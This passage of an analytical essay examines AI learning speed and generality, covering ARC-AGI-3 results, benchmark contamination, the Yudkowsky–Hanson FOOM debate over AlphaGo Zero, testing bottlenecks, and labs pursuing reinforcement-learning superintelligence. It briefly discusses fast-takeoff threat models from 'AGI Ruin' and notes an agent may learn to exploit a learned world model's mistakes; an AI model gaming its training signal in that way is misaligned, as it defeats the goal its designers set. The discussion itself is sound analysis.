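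With the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Astra's results are much better evidence of generality in the first sense than anything AlphaZero did, because a single set of weights handled many unfamiliar games. After these results, the foundation's view in *ARC-AGI-3* that the latest reasoning models showed "limited ability to cover novel domains" is out of date.

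The games still have a good deal in common with Go. As ARC Prize notes, they have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The game also doesn't change while the model thinks. Ordinary work is different. The research organisation Epoch AI tried six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, on tasks from its own staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

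### Tests that control for supplied knowledge

Designers can get a high score by supplying a system with knowledge, as Chollet warned. To guard against this, the foundation kept the test questions secret for its earlier puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but found that this wasn't enough, because a company can generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train on those. The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the numbers in a puzzle by the colours that ARC uses for them, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

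For ARC-AGI-3, the designers therefore tried to make the games differ from one another and from existing video games. They tested whether the games differed from one another by looking for one program that could solve two of them and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If they found one, the games were probably too similar. This test applies the idea behind Chollet's definition of priors, which also measures knowledge by program length. The test doesn't control for what models learn in pretraining, and the published scores don't show how much practice the companies gave their models on games of this kind.

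A more direct control is to leave out pretraining. CompressARC, which trains a small network on one puzzle at a time with no pretraining or outside data, solved about 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to ARC Prize. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in 2026. The best large models now score over 95%. The difference gives a rough idea of how much pretraining and size contribute together, but not how much each contributes separately.

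Such controls also help interpret the results of systems that do use pretraining. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent that scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard while running offline on one graphics processor. The agent kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the ideas it had ruled out. Its weights were not trained on the test games, which excludes one source of supplied knowledge, but it still started from a large pretrained model. Frieder attributes its success to many design choices rather than any single part.

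Demis Hassabis has proposed a more ambitious test. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), the test would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The system would have plenty of human knowledge, but the answer could not be in its training data. The test would also go beyond games and proofs, because no program can check a new theory of physics the way Lean checks a proof.

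The system would start with a lot of relevant knowledge. By 1911 physicists had special relativity, and Einstein had already argued that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. Success would show that the system could combine this knowledge in a new way, roughly as Einstein did.

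The experimenters would have to be careful to keep their own knowledge out of the experiment. Later editions of old books or misdated documents could reveal the answer, and asking for a theory in which gravity bends space and time would give away the central idea. If the system produced 1,000 theories and a physicist picked the right one, the physicist would have supplied the most important judgement. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because there is far less text from before 1911 than the companies use now, and the system might have had too little to learn from.

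One way to reduce these problems would be to have the system commit to a single theory and then compare its predictions with later measurements. The bending of starlight by the Sun would be a good test. Einstein's 1911 prediction was about half the value he later derived from general relativity, so a system that merely repeated the physics in its training data would get the wrong answer.

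## What the results show about learning speed in open domains

AlphaGo Zero's three days of training also became evidence in an older debate about how suddenly AI might overtake people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson had been arguing since 2008 about "FOOM", Yudkowsky's name for one AI system becoming far more capable than anything else in the world within weeks or hours. Whether AlphaGo Zero makes such a jump more likely depends on why it learned so fast and whether the same causes operate in open domains, which have no complete rulebook, no fast and faithful simulator and no exact automatic score.

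### Yudkowsky's argument from Go

Much of the debate was about what Hanson called "content", meaning everything people have learned and built over many generations. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, Hanson thought people with better-designed brains, alone in a forest, would still lose to the rest of humanity, who could draw on civilisation. Yudkowsky thought the design of a mind, its "architecture", mattered more, since humans had overtaken animals that had a head start of millions of years.

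In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in October 2017, MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky argued that the new program had tested this disagreement. People needed centuries to work out how to play Go well, but AlphaGo Zero discarded all their knowledge and was stronger after three days. Yudkowsky concluded that human content was a poor barrier to rapid gains. DeepMind had also built the program alone, with a simple design, whereas Hanson expected progress to need components from many companies. Computer Go had gone from no real threat to professionals to far beyond them in about two years, although no AI was improving its own design. Yudkowsky had expected the fastest gains to come from such self-improvement, so he took this speed as a sign that rapid gains could happen without it. He granted that AlphaGo Zero was clearly not a general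 AI.

Two details of his account are misleading. He describes AlphaGo Zero as "built entirely out of neural nets", with one network that selects the moves, which suggests that it no longer used tree search. The finished player still used it, and was more than 2,000 Elo points weaker without it. He may have made this mistake because he describes tree search as random games played to the end. AlphaGo Zero dropped the random games but kept the tree search. He also compares the training to Paul Christiano's "capability amplification", in which a weak system is made stronger with extra computation and then learns to imitate the stronger version. The comparison is good, but the extra computation in AlphaGo Zero is the tree search.

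Only the finished program ran on the "4 TPUs". Silver and colleagues used 64 graphics processors and 19 other servers just to adjust the network's weights, and self-play needed far more. At 0.4 seconds a move and an assumed 200 moves a game, each game takes 80 seconds, so 4.9 million games would take over 12 years if played one after another. To finish in three days, the program must have been playing about 1,500 games at once.

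DeepMind's lead was also brief. Yudkowsky suggested that other groups might be unable to build AlphaGo Zero because they lacked Google's chips or DeepMind's expertise. Facebook soon reproduced the method, and by 2019 KataGo had overtaken Facebook's program using far less computing power. This fits Hanson's expectation that improvements spread.

Yudkowsky used the example again in 2022 in "AGI Ruin", an essay on MIRI's website about the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He writes that AlphaZero passed all human knowledge of Go "after a day or so of self-play". This is fair, since after eight hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol. He concludes from this that neither human ability nor human learning speed will limit AGI, and adds that much smarter systems could learn from less evidence than people need.

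Go is good evidence that AI systems can exceed human ability, but poor evidence about whether they can learn from less experience than people. AlphaGo Zero learned quickly, overtaking the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after 36 hours, halfway through its training. But by then it had played roughly 2.4 million games, while a professional who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000.

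### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied that the example was too narrow to settle much. The debate was about whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks about as broad as the economy. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero was one more. People solve most problems with complicated combinations of these tools, and managing the complexity is usually the hard part. Hanson had never ruled out the discovery of another simple tool, so he learned little from this one.

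This is a good answer about breadth, but it understates how unusual AlphaGo Zero was. Earlier Go programs combined many handcrafted features and rules of thumb, and AlphaGo Zero replaced most of them with one simple method. If simple methods kept replacing complicated ones in ever broader fields, Hanson's position would become hard to defend. Language models have since moved some way in that direction, because a single network can translate, write code and play unfamiliar games. But they learned these skills from an enormous amount of human writing, which is the content Hanson said an AI would need.

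Yudkowsky had also anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. He answered that people still took centuries to learn the game. He wrote that anyone who relies on the objection must assume that the wider world contains many facts that even a very fast thinker would find hard to learn. He asked his opponents to write this assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

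The answer is only partly right. Centuries of human play show that Go is hard to think through. But everything about the game follows from its rules, so a player already has all the facts and faster thinking is enough. Whether a new drug damages the liver does not follow from any rules that people know, so someone has to test it. The assumption Yudkowsky wanted written down is therefore false for some fields and quite reasonable for others.

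Later assessments of the exchange are divided. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, reviews the predictions the two men made between 2008 and 2013. It finds Yudkowsky right that AI would arrive before computer copies of human brains, and that a hand-built database of facts called Cyc was a dead end. It finds Hanson right that AI designs would become more alike, that improvements would spread from one project to another, and that computing power would matter a great deal. Overall, it puts Hanson slightly ahead.

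The review counts AlphaGo Zero as some evidence for Yudkowsky on human content, and language models as possibly more important evidence for Hanson. It concludes that the predictions were too vague for either man to claim victory. One reader replied that game-playing AI had so far been "an exception rather than the rule", because the most useful systems relied heavily on imitating human experts. Results from StarCraft support this reply. In short training runs without human games, AlphaStar ended up weaker than the easiest built-in opponent.

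### Experience per day and skill per experience

Both sides of the debate talk about speed as if it were one quantity, but it has two parts:

skill gained per day = experience per day × skill gained per unit of experience

A program that learns little from each game can still improve fast if it plays enough of them. AlphaGo Zero played about 1.6 million games a day, while a very keen student might play eight. Even if the student learned 1,000 times as much from each game, the program would improve about 200 times as fast. This estimate is only approximate, since a beginner learns more from a game than a master does.

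The table converts some training runs into the time they would take at a human pace, without breaks for food or sleep.

| Experience | Assumed human pace | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games | One hour per game | 560 years |
| AlphaZero's 21 million games of Go | One hour per game | 2,400 years |
| AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess | One hour per game | 5,000 years |
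| AlphaGo Zero's 1.6 trillion simulated moves | One second per move | 50,000 years |

In the video game Dota 2, the second version of OpenAI Five played for about 7,000 years of game time. "Three days against centuries" therefore compares elapsed time, not amounts of practice. The *Nature* paper on AlphaGo Zero attributes human knowledge of Go to "millions of games played over thousands of years". Humans have probably played many more games than that, in which case AlphaGo Zero needed less experience than humanity as a whole, though far more than any one player has had.

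Training times also depend on the number of machines. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish in four hours, but it used 5,000 chips to generate its games. That is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip, not counting the 64 newer chips that Silver and colleagues used to train the network. On one chip, the same algorithm would have learned as much from each game, but its progress would not have seemed sudden.

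### Four conditions that made practice cheap

DeepMind could use computer chips to generate experience at this rate because Go meets four conditions: the rules are known, a computer can simulate a game much faster than people can play one, the final score is exact, and a program can freely return to any earlier position. Go's simple rules made it easy to practise, though still hard to master. Other fields meet these conditions to very different degrees.

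| Field | Known rules | Fast simulation | Exact scoring | Free resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a proof checker | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a formal statement | Yes |
| Software | Yes for the code, no for what users want | Usually | Only as good as the tests | Yes in a test copy, no in live use |
| Robotics | Approximately | Yes, but with errors | Sometimes | No |
| Drug trials | No | No | No, only statistical estimates after a delay | No |

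Mathematics is the domain closest to Go, and Yudkowsky's reply to the objection about closed systems works well there, because a mathematician with a faster mind needs no new facts about the world to prove a theorem. AI has also advanced most dramatically in mathematics, with the computer-checked proofs of 2026. But the score measures only whether a proof is correct, and people still have to judge which theorems are worth proving.

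In software, an AI agent can run its code within seconds and restore a saved copy if something breaks. If a full set of tests takes ten minutes, one agent can get up to 144 results a day, and 1,000 agents can get up to 144,000. But tests catch only faults that somebody thought to test for. It still takes as long as before to find out whether customers will like a new feature or whether a database will cope with a year of growth.

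Physicists know the laws of motion that govern robots, but a simulator only approximates effects such as friction, soft materials and worn gears. Practice on a real robot avoids these errors but is slow. If each attempt to pick up an object takes ten seconds and putting it back takes another ten, one robot can make 4,320 attempts a day and would need about three years to make 4.9 million. If none broke down, a hundred robots could make that many in 11 days.

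Drug trials meet none of the conditions. Researchers have to wait a year to learn whether patients are healthier a year after treatment, however many computers they have. They also can't return a patient to an earlier state and try another drug, so they compare groups of patients, which gives an estimate with a margin of error.

### Robots that learn in real time

Robots can nevertheless learn quickly without a simulator. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Wu, Escontrela and colleagues reported that a four-legged robot learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour. It started from random weights and practised only in the real world, with a reward designed by people. Between real movements, it trained on imagined ones, using a world model that it learned as it went. When the researchers began pushing it, it adapted within ten minutes.

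Robot arms given more help have learned harder tasks in similar times. *Precise and dexterous robotic manipulation via human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for precise assembly and two-armed work. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of practice, after which the robots almost always succeeded. At 20 seconds an attempt, two hours allow only 360 attempts, so the robots gained far more skill per attempt than AlphaGo Zero did.

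Much of that skill came from people. They demonstrated each task first, corrected the robot while it practised, and supplied examples of success and failure to train a separate network that gave the reward. The vision network was already trained on photographs. The designers thus used built-in knowledge and human guidance to make up for the robot's limited experience. The result is good evidence that a robot can learn one well-defined task quickly, but each new task needs new demonstrations and a new reward.

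Some researchers want robots to learn with less computing as well. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Mahmood (2025), contrasts streaming methods with most deep reinforcement learning, which stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly in batches. Streaming methods use each piece of experience when it arrives and then discard the raw record. Mahmood's reasons for streaming include fast adaptation and continual learning on limited hardware. But replaying stored experience is one way to learn more from each attempt, so a streaming robot needs less memory but not necessarily less practice.

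### When testing sets the pace

If thinking gets faster and testing does not, testing takes up more and more of the total time. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. An imaginary drug project might need three years of design and analysis and seven years of trials. If AI does the design and analysis 100 times as fast, those three years shrink to 11 days, but the project still takes just over seven years, so it is only 1.4 times as fast overall.

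The same can happen in any research that ends in slow tests. When the early stages get easier, the bottleneck moves to the later ones, and untested ideas pile up. Researchers might still be testing as many ideas as before, and better ones, with many more to choose from, so a growing backlog would not mean that science had slowed down.

That possibility is also the main weakness of the drug example, which treats the amount of testing as fixed even though better thinking can reduce it. If one drug candidate in ten succeeds, a company needs ten trials on average for each success. If AI picked candidates well enough that half succeeded, the company would need two. Each trial would take as long as before, but the same number of trials would produce five times as many successes.

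### Four ways to learn faster

Learned simulators are the most direct reason to doubt that learning in open domains will always be slow. A system could gather a little real experience, learn a model of the world from it and then practise inside the model at any speed, as DreamerV3 did in Minecraft. This lets the system make more use of the data it already has, but it can't reveal a side effect that appears nowhere in that data, and an agent may learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

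Pretraining helps in a different way, by reducing what remains to be learned. "AGI Ruin" mentions a limit from information theory, which is that one bit of unexpected information can rule out at most half of the possibilities, weighted by their probability. Finding the one effective compound among 1,024 equally promising ones therefore takes at least ten yes-or-no results, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. If a system's earlier knowledge has reduced the list to four, two results may be enough. Richer measurements also help, since a detailed blood test contains far more than one bit.

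The best evidence for this route comes from ARC-AGI-3. In games it had never seen, GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the human baseline. It gained more skill per unit of experience than people, whereas AlphaGo Zero gained far less. Yudkowsky's expectation that machines would learn from less evidence than people has therefore come true in at least one setting, though the games had fixed rules and exact goals, and the model had the help of the human content that he thought a good design could discard.

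Better algorithms can also help a system gain more skill from the same amount of experience. More of KataGo's efficiency gain came from general improvements than from knowledge of Go. *Toward sample-efficient agentic post-training* (Golatkar, 2026) now pursues the same aim for language-model agents, with five lessons on learning more from each training run.

Finally, a developer can run many copies of a system and combine what they learn, whereas each human student has to learn Go separately. Copies save the most time when the experiments don't depend on one another. A company that could run 1,024 drug trials at once would have all the results after one round. But with 200 patients in each trial, it would need more than 200,000 patients, and copying the system would not provide them. When each experiment depends on the result of the last, extra copies have to wait for that result too.

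"AGI Ruin" does not assume that an AI can practice extensively in every domain. Yudkowsky's example of a dangerous ability is building nanotechnology, machines on the scale of molecules, and he accepts that a million failed attempts would be too expensive. He infers that an AI able to build it must have learned general skills in settings where training is less expensive, then applied them to nanotechnology. His case for rapid gains in open domains therefore depends on transfer between fields. AlphaGo Zero provides no evidence of such transfer, since it learned only Go.

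### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to extend reinforcement learning well beyond games. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's goal is superintelligence. The new staff include Junhyuk Oh, first author of the paper on DiscoRL's machine-made learning rule.

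The fullest description of the plan comes from two of the company's investors, Huang and Lin. Their *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes a "superlearner" that would use its own experience to discover all knowledge, from basic movements to new science, with no pretraining or imitation. It would learn "in a world built to teach it" and might even derive the laws of physics.

Those words matter because somebody has to build that world. If it is a simulator, its designers decide how objects move in it and what earns a reward. An agent can work out the laws of physics there only if the designers put them in, and it would then be rediscovering their knowledge. Real laboratories do not have this problem, but they provide experience only as fast as real experiments can run. A rich artificial world could still teach general skills that carry over, such as how to plan or design an experiment.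 The small networks that Cowsik and colleagues trained on computer-generated programs are modest evidence that practice in an artificial world can transfer to natural data.

Ineffable's public news has been about staff, funding and equipment rather than research results. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) describes an agreement for computing power. These facts show that investors have confidence in Silver, but they are not evidence that a superlearner works. More computing power would mainly give an agent more experience each day, provided the company has a suitable world for it to practise in.

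### Oak Lab and the big world hypothesis

In July 2026, Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's start-up, to found Oak Lab. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes their target as an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. An agent learning in real time would get only one second of experience per second, so it would have to learn a great deal from each.

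Their reason is what Javed calls the big world hypothesis. *AI Seminar Series 2023*, the programme of the Alberta research institute Amii, defines it as the idea that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. An agent that small could not store a perfect solution, so it would do better to keep adjusting an imperfect one to whatever part of the world it was in. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Javed extend the point to simulators, which are also much smaller than the world, and consider synthetic data "a big mistake".

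*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the agent as part of its own environment, so the world is always bigger than the agent, however much capacity the agent has.

If the hypothesis is correct, an agent that stops learning will eventually meet something it can't handle. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, Oak Lab believes the world is too large for any model to learn everything in advance. That doesn't imply that pretraining is a mistake, because a model might still learn enough in advance to pick up the rest quickly, as GPT-6 Astra did with unfamiliar games.

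Oak Lab's first published result is about separating useful signals from noise. Suppose a network predicts ice-cream sales from the temperature and a random number. After each error, the standard training method adjusts the weights for both inputs, so the network partly learns the noise. Sutton's older algorithm, IDBD, gives every weight its own learning rate. It raises the rate when successive corrections are in the same direction, as they would be for temperature, and lowers it when they cancel out. The Next Web reports that a new version for neural networks, NetworkIDBD, learned the real pattern in tests where the standard method failed.

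This evidence is relevant because an agent that ignores noise should learn more from each experience. But the tests cover only one part of learning, and nobody has yet shown such an agent learning a skill in an open domain faster than existing systems.

The full design, called OaK, also needs parts that do not exist yet. In a lecture in May 2026, reported by The Tech (2026), Sutton said that an agent should set its own smaller problems, much as people decide to learn to ride a bicycle, because designers can't build in every possible one. Two technical problems are still unsolved. The first is that a network can forget old things when it learns new ones, which Sutton considers "totally curable". The second is that a network has to keep constructing new features of its situation out of those it already has.
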